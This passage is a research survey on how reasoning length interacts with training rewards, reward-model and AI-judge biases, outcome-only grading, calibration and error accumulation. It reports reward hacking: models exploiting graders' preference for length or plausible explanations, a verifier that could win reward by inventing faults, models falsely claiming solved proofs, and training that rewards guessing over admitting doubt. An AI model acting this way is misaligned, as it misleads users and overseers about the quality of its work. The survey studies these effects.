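Even training on good solutions can make small models worse. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to mathematics problems. They averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

With 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B lost about three-quarters of its original accuracy. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 50% to 45%. Responses also became much longer. The share of the Qwen models' responses containing some form of reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without.

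Training on more examples reversed most of the decline. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 to pass its original score. Two of the smallest models never recovered through fine-tuning alone. After 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

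As the number of examples grew, responses became shorter and more accurate. Luo and colleagues suspect that models first copy the style of long reasoning, such as writing "wait" and restating equations, and learn its substance later. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the extra steps, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

The experiment varied the number of long examples but not their length, so it doesn't show whether 8,000 short solutions would have done less harm. The number of examples per update also varied, from 8 in the smallest run to 128 in the largest, while the learning rate stayed the same. This makes the smallest run's updates noisier and may account for some of the damage.

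The effects carried over into reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Models fine-tuned on 8,000 long examples stayed less accurate and more long-winded than models fine-tuned on none. Those fine-tuned on 128,000 improved faster and ended up more accurate, including the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy had fallen after fine-tuning.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek solutions. Such a model may never reach an answer, which is a different problem from making more mistakes in its reasoning.

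### An attempt to teach stopping that backfired

Nous Research's *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reasoning ran too long. None of its training examples exceeded 16,000 tokens, but on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 60% of its responses filled the entire 40,960-token context without finishing.

The researchers tried to teach the model to stop reasoning. They collected 10,709 of its own overlong chains, cut each one at 20,000 tokens, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model write an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples mixed with some of its earlier training data. In a control run, they replaced the truncated chains with the same number of ordinary examples. In another run, the model saw the truncated chains but learned only from the end-of-reasoning marker and the token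 that ends the response. The table gives the share of responses that failed to finish reasoning within the limit.

| Benchmark | Before | Control run | Truncated chains, learning from every token | Truncated chains, learning only when to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2% | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9% | 17.6% | 34.9% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 18.2% | 30.0% | 49.6% | 0.4% |
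| LiveCodeBench | 60.0% | 24.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |

Training on every token of the truncated chains made overlong reasoning more common on three of the four benchmarks. The control run is a fairer comparison, because further training changed the rates even without the truncated chains. Compared with the control run, the rate of overlong reasoning was 15 to 20 points higher and accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower across all four benchmarks.

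Each truncated example demonstrated stopping once but also contained about 20,000 tokens of the kind of reasoning that had failed to stop. Teknium and colleagues don't fully understand the result, but their best guess is that certain phrases, such as a series of sentences beginning with "Alternatively", tend to set off more reasoning, and that training on overlong chains makes the model write those phrases more often. They also saw frequent loops and gibberish in the data. So the experiment shows the harm of imitating overlong, often degenerate reasoning, not of imitating long reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

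Learning only when to end nearly eliminated the overruns, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.0% to 35.4%. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, overruns stayed below 1% and accuracy was 55.4%, so the earlier 20,000-token limit probably cut off some useful reasoning.

### How reward models learned to prefer longer text

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the quality of an essay or of medical advice. For such tasks, developers often train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score. Its training data consist of pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and training reduces the loss

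−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If people choose the longer response in most pairs, a score that simply rises with length already lowers this loss. Length is also much easier to detect than quality.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model of this kind and found a strong correlation between score and length. Language models trained against such scores also produced longer text that was not more helpful, which suggests that the correlation was not simply due to longer responses being better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singhal and others in which much of the gain in reward during this kind of training came from longer responses rather than better ones.

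To reduce the bias towards length, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together. The smaller one received inputs scrambled with random noise, so that it could learn little except crude features such as length. This reduced the pressure on the larger model to learn them, and the researchers used only the larger one to train the language model.

Later developers curated their preference data to remove the bias, and some seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one, which was either about 171 words or padded to about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models penalised the padding,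 and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of correcting for length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

### Graders that score each step

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, so a preference for length would directly affect how it scores reasoning. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 lengthen individual steps without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer versions consistently got higher scores.

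They then corrected the scores for length and used the grader to pick the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On 500 MATH problems, the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 tokens to 313, and accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%. The grader's bias had therefore made it pass over some correct, shorter solutions. Subtracting points for length shortened the chosen solutions a little but left accuracy at 44.8%, so a general preference for shorter solutions was not enough to improve accuracy. With solutions from a weaker model, the full correction raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on the same problems.

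### AI judges

Many developers now use general-purpose language models to judge responses. Measurements from 2026 don't show that these judges generally prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured responses expanded with filler, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter response was incomplete, all of them usually preferred the longer one, as they should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but this result comes from one benchmark and one set of instructions.

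Tests can also miss a bias against length, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* CALM, a benchmark of judges' biases, pads only the worse of two answers, so a bias against padding pushes a judge towards the better one. The bias causes errors only when the better answer is padded, as it was in Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models.

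Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can also change a judge's verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges to assess answers to factual questions with or without the chain of thought. In one set, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% with the reasoning, but it also rejected more correct answers. When Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant facts to the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, even though this made the chain longer.

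Plausibility seems to persuade judges more than length does. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to wrong answers made 14 judges reject them less often, by about 13 percentage points on average. A judge accepted over a third of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with such an explanation, but only 10% when the added text did not support the answer.

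A judge that doesn't favour length in itself can still train a model to write longer responses, because a longer response has more chances to include what the judge rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. Criteria that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them.

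*How2Everything* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write step-by-step instructions, using GRPO with an AI judge's score as a reward. When the reward also kept responses close to the length of a reference answer, responses averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6. Without that length term, they averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0. The researchers attribute the higher score to verbosity, but the longer instructions may also have been more complete, and the judge's score can't separate the two effects.

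## What grading by the final answer leaves unchecked

Long text sways some graders, but it cannot sway a program that only compares a final answer with a stored one. However, such a program also ignores everything before the answer, so a model could earn full reward for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer here.

### Equal credit for unequal reasoning

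Suppose the question is how many multiples of 7 there are from 50 to 150. The smallest is 56, or 7 × 8, and the largest is 147, or 7 × 21, so the answer is 21 − 8 + 1 = 14. Now suppose a model starts from 49, or 7 × 7, which is outside the range, then subtracts 7 from 21 and does not add the 1 needed to count both ends. It also gets 14. Either error alone would have produced a wrong answer (15 or 13), but together they cancel. If the range began at 49, the starting point would be right, and the remaining error would give 14 instead of 15.

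Another response might try one total after another for 6,000 tokens and settle on 14 because it came up most often. All three responses earn a reward of 1.

A plain outcome reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. If another 5,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 51%, they would raise the expected reward by 0.01, so the model does better by writing them. A length penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens would subtract 0.05, making it better to stop. A token limit doesn't affect the reward until the response runs out of room, at which point the model usually loses the whole reward. A plain outcome reward therefore encourages any amount of extra text that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely, though it doesn't reward length itself.

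Errors do cancel in practice. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give examples from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model. In one AIME problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The model counted how many of the 256 colourings work for each number of blue corners.

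| Blue corners | Colourings that work | The model's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three wrong counts add up to the right total. The errors cancel so exactly that the answer may have come from the model's training data, a possibility that Wen and colleagues rule out only for the 2025 competition.

Most errors in a long chain of thought have no effect on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how the steps in reasoning models' chains depend on one another. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% did not feed into the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of work and went back. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one. So when an error did feed into the answer, the answer was still correct about three times in ten. Because these figures are shares of errors rather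 than answers, they don't show how many correct answers rest on a mistake. They do suggest that counting the mistakes in a long chain exaggerates the harm.

Serious flaws seem to be more common when a model settles on an answer early. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model audited chains of thought on four benchmarks, covering both right and wrong answers. On commonsense questions, chains that were confident early averaged 0.43 critical flaws, compared with 0.14 for chains in which confidence grew gradually. On law school admission questions, the figures were 4.75 and 3.71. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, they were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.73.

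### When the task was to write a proof

When a question asks for a proof, a correct conclusion is not enough. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models each attempt all six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Graders who had been on national olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection scored each proof out of 7.

By then, the leading models rivalled top human competitors in contests that ask for numerical answers. On the proofs, seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Flawed logic was the most common failure, and some models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

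Petrov and colleagues trace several of these habits to training on final answers. Models often checked a pattern on a few small numbers and then claimed that it always held, which may be good enough when only the answer counts. On a problem that asked for all the numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualified, but it put only 2 in the box for final answers. Training on outcome rewards typically requires this boxed format.

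The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare models trained with different rewards. Olympiad proofs are also harder than numerical contest problems, so the low scores don't measure how often the models reached correct numerical answers through bad reasoning.

### Training on graded proofs

These results are out of date, because models have become far better at writing proofs. An early sign was the DeepSeek model described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeekMath-V2* argues that outcome rewards are an unreliable guide to correct reasoning and don't apply to theorems, which often have no final answer to check. The researchers replaced the answer checker with a verifier, a language model that looks for faults in a proof and scores it 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed.

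To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The closer the verifier's score was to the mathematicians', the higher its reward. But the verifier could still earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. So the researchers trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. After they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

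They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Provided the response has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessed score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

where accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the verifier's. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks for quality. In practice, a model that overrates its proof would probably lose marks there too.

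| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

This training gives a model some reward for admitting that its proof has failed, whereas an outcome reward would give it none. Before the training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved.

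In the final tests, graded by mathematicians, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each hard problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't compare the model with one trained on final answers and given the same amount of search, so it's unclear how much the new reward contributed. Still, the result shows that much more reasoning can improve proofs when the model has learned to check them.

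This approach depends on the verifier, and ordinary language models have often graded poorly. When Petrov and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 as graders, both inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22, even with a grading scheme and a correct solution. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives more recent examples. One grader solved the problem itself and confirmed the final answer, but missed that the student's steps were out of order. Another detected the scrambled order but made up a justification and gave full marks.

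Formal proof languages such as Lean avoid this problem because a program can check every step, and a developer could use the result as the reward. But Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor slip can make the program reject an otherwise valid proof.

### The case for grading only answers

Wen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards encourage sound reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. They set out to explain a puzzling result about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Reinforcement learning improves accuracy on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original pretrained model often matches or beats the trained one. Yue and others concluded in 2025 that this training adds no new ability and only makes existing good solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues reply that the pretrained model reaches many of its right answers by luck,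 which is bound to happen with enough attempts.

CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Suppose two of four attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them uses correct reasoning. Five of the six possible pairs of attempts include a right answer, so Pass@2 is 83%. Only three pairs include the attempt with correct reasoning, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

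The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards with DAPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024, with an especially large gap on AIME 2025. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another set of contest problems, because the pretrained model could already solve most of those problems within a few tries. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement.

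An eight-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought three times. The trained model scored well even when all three verdicts had to be favourable, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. A model used as a judge can still make mistakes, and it may be more likely to approve reasoning that resembles its own.

They also offer a theorem. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound response reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. With a large group of responses, the average advantages in GRPO are

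sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer (α > β), training makes it more common.

For instance, if p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, then 42% of responses are correct and σ is about 0.49. Sound responses have an average advantage of +0.97. Unsound ones average −0.24, which is negative only because most of them reach a wrong answer. However, 24 of every 42 correct responses are unsound, and each of them gets an advantage of +1.18, the same as a correct sound response.

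The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one category. A shortcut that works 60% of the time beats the 42% average, so its average advantage is +0.36 and training reinforces it. This stops once the model gets more than 60% of its answers right, because the shortcut is then below average. But if a shortcut works more often than the sound method, perhaps because the sound method involves long calculations, training can keep reinforcing it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning. Their proof also leaves out length normalisation and clipping, and it applies to the training questions but doesn't guarantee the same result on new ones.

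They use the same argument to explain why responses get longer. If long chains are right more often than short ones, an outcome reward makes long chains more common. They suggest that on simple problems this may become a bias that accounts for overthinking.

In a repeat of the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning. GRPO-style training can do little to correct these flaws, because the advantages fall to zero once every response to a question is correct. So outcome rewards probably improve reasoning on the whole, but they stop correcting it on any question where flawed methods reliably give the right answer.

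### Guessing instead of admitting doubt

Most tests and most outcome rewards give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that "I don't know" is then never the best response. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below an acceptable answer that contains made-up facts.

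"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 90%. A model that is 80% sure should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

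*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that four models declined unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key fact missing, less often after training only on questions with answers. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained with PPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Their instructions told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward because every problem had a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it.

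In another run, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions that o3-mini wrote, and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. The table compares the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Measure | Answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
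| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 (contest problems) | 57% | 50% |

The fix had small drawbacks, and the smallest model declined often only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Shi and colleagues take the 99% as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored even higher. The experiment shows an effect of the reward, but it did not vary reasoning length, and a model could learn the same behaviour whether it reasons briefly or at length.

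### Longer reasoning about facts

Writing more can help a model work out a sum, but not an arbitrary date it never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without web access. They varied reasoning length through effort settings and token budgets, or by adding "Wait" when a model tried to stop. They asked most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

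For most models, accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort but was about as accurate. Gemini 2.5 improved by over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This was because it often couldn't finish reasoning with the smaller budget. Doubling the budget again didn't improve accuracy further.

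Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increases were 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's new errors (95%) came on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort, so longer reasoning mostly made this model more willing to guess.

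Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer, mainly because they declined to answer more often. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the avoided errors on SimpleQA became "I don't know" and 7% became correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. In one case the model first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then made up supporting details until it was fairly confident. They describe this as confirmation bias, and report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. These figures are relative to the reasoning's length, so if the reasoning grew eightfold, the answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. At high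 effort the model spent much longer reasoning after first writing the answer, but it did not necessarily settle on that answer sooner.

These experiments changed the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and questions the same, so they are good evidence that more reasoning can make some models less reliable on factual questions. They don't show that training for length caused the guessing, and the two exceptions suggest that the guessing isn't inevitable.

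### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

A model that can't avoid errors could at least warn users about them. Its stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improves calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The study compared six reasoning models with versions that did not reason at length, on six sets of questions, and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was right 72.7% of the time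 with a calibration error of 0.042. Its counterpart was right 71.8% of the time with an error of 0.129, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at various points to ask for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning continued, and it got worse when they removed the models' backtracking and exploration of alternatives from the text. The reported scores for QwQ and for Qwen3's reasoning mode are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error and puts up to six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

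Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the scientists' confidence labels (from low to very high), and asked models to restore them. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget grew, it increasingly rated the statements as more certain than the scientists had. Even with its best budget, it chose the right label only 45% of the time, compared with 88% when it could search the web. Overconfidence also grew with the budget in a similar test on causes of cancer.

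The two studies measure different kinds of confidence. Lacombe and colleagues tested whether models could judge how confident experts were in a statement, not how confident the models were in their own answers. A model could overstate the certainty of climate findings and still assign low confidence to its own doubtful answers. The task also depends heavily on information, and web search may have found the published labels. Yoon and colleagues tested models' confidence in their own answers, which is more relevant, but they mainly compared long reasoning with little reasoning. That doesn't show what happens when a reasoning model's budget keeps growing.

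Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration eventually worsens as the reasoning budget grows. But in the only model they tested at several budgets, a small one, calibration error fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.015 with the heaviest. On balance, some reasoning seems to help a model judge its own answers. The clearest sign that more reasoning can hurt is the increase in guessing that Zhao and colleagues found on factual questions.

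### Scores at a single effort setting

Zhao and colleagues could see that increase only because they ran each model at several settings and counted wrong answers separately from declined ones. On FRAMES, a set of factual questions that take several steps, GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled in length. A score from high effort alone would not have shown that medium effort did just as well. Measuring only accuracy would also have hidden most of the increase in wrong answers on SimpleQA.

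Many published results come from a single reasoning setting. Petrov and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at high effort and capped several others at 64,000 tokens, which is a sensible way to find out what models can do at their best. Artificial Analysis's 2026 entry for Claude Fable 5.2 also uses the maximum setting, though it reports how many tokens the model used. But a single score, even with a token count, can't show whether accuracy was still rising as reasoning increased, had levelled off or had started to fall.

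To find out whether a model guesses more when it reasons longer, testers would need to give it the same questions at several effort settings. For each setting, they would need to report how many tokens it used and the shares of questions it answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. They would also need to choose the questions carefully, because accuracy doesn't decline with length on many standard benchmarks, and the model could still be guessing more often on other questions.

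## How errors build up and answers scatter as reasoning grows

When a model becomes less accurate as it reasons longer, mistakes may be building up over the extra steps, or its answers may be scattering more widely. Either could happen in a model whose training never favoured longer reasoning.

### Easier steps, but more of them

A model can make a long calculation easier by splitting it into smaller steps, but each step is also another chance to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, turn this trade-off into a formula. If a model splits a task into N steps, the simplest version gives the probability of a correct answer as

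A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N

Here T is the number of operations in the task, M is the number the model can handle in one step, C is the greatest difficulty training prepared it for, and α is a constant. T/C is the chance that the model sets up a step wrongly, for instance by miscopying the numbers it still has to add. T/(NM) is the chance that it sets up the step correctly but gets the wrong result. T/(NM) falls as N grows, because each step contains less work. The formula raises the whole bracket to the power N because every step has to be right.

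For example, with the invented values T/M = 1, T/C = 0.02 and α = 1, the probability of a correct answer is [(1 − 1/N) × 0.98]^N.

| Steps | Every result right | Every step set up right | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 96% | 24% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 28% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 24% |
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Going from two steps to five raises accuracy because each step becomes much easier. After that, making the steps smaller helps little, while each added step brings another risk of a setup error. Accuracy peaks at six steps. Doubling the model's ability (M) would lower the best number to three, with 54% accuracy. Doubling the task's difficulty (T) would raise it to eight, with 7% accuracy. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, the best length increases with difficulty and decreases with ability.

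The benefit of splitting is small in this example because the formula makes a step's error rate proportional to its size. Halving the size of each step halves its error rate but doubles the number of steps, so the expected number of wrong results stays the same. If a step of half the size were only a quarter as error-prone, accuracy would peak at about 75%, at seven steps. Wu and colleagues show that a peak also exists for a broad class of other error rates, but how much a model gains by reaching it depends heavily on which error rate is realistic.

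### Evidence for a best length

The cleanest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to add long lists of numbers. The worked solutions used for training ranged from one addition per step to many. At test time, a control token set the size of the steps, so the researchers could vary the number of steps while keeping the model and the problem the same. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers.

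They found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. They had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions to each of a set of hard questions from the MATH benchmark, varying the length as much as possible. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. This probably overstates the gap because the researchers picked the best length after seeing the results and used only 30 questions per model. These were also not reasoning models. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested some reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found a different best length for each combination of model and task. Beyond that length, it reports only a correlation between more tokens and lower accuracy.

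If there is a best length for reasoning, training on an outcome reward might find it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 model that had learned to solve sums of 24 additions in steps of various sizes. It was right 96% of the time with 5 steps and 68% with 24. After 40 updates with PPO and a plain outcome reward, it mostly used 5 steps. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, its responses also got shorter as its accuracy improved.

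Their theory predicts this because the most accurate length earns the most reward. But the proof models training as a choice among a few fixed lengths and omits length normalisation, which could shift the model away from the most accurate length.

Other theories also predict that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, so the pattern doesn't prove that accumulated errors are the cause. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) explains it as a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting, by analogy with a model that has trained too little or too much. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, the best reasoning length also increased with problem difficulty and decreased with the model's capacity.

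### Repairing mistakes

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as another way of dividing up the task, but a model that checks its work can sometimes undo a mistake. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting all 50 right is about 36%. If the model caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistake would be about 90%. *ReasoningFlow* also found that most erroneous steps never feed into the final answer, so the formula's assumption is too pessimistic.

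Recovery is far from certain, though. *Re²* (2026) cut off responses that had ended in a wrong answer and had the model continue from that point. For most of them, keeping the first 20% made the model substantially less accurate than starting afresh, and keeping more lowered accuracy further. The model wrote new continuations each time, so the poor results can't simply reflect bad luck later in the original response. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that a model can also reach the correct answer and then move away from it.

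### When a model's own mistakes mislead it

If errors were independent, a model would make them at the same rate however many mistakes it had already made. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total, without writing out any reasoning. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

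Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in over half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To test whether the length of the conversation alone caused that decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier turns were all correct, so length alone had little effect on them, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more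 of them.

This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the errors. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. The setup may also have protected them, because it removed their reasoning from earlier turns and they worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Within one long chain of reasoning, a model still has access to all its earlier steps, so this result doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to their own mistakes there.

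Sinha and colleagues tested how much work a model could do in a single response. They gave it many words at once and looked for the most it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it repaired none of them, its result would mean about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

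The same mathematics that makes errors accumulate also makes small improvements valuable. If each step succeeds with probability p and no mistake is repairable, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

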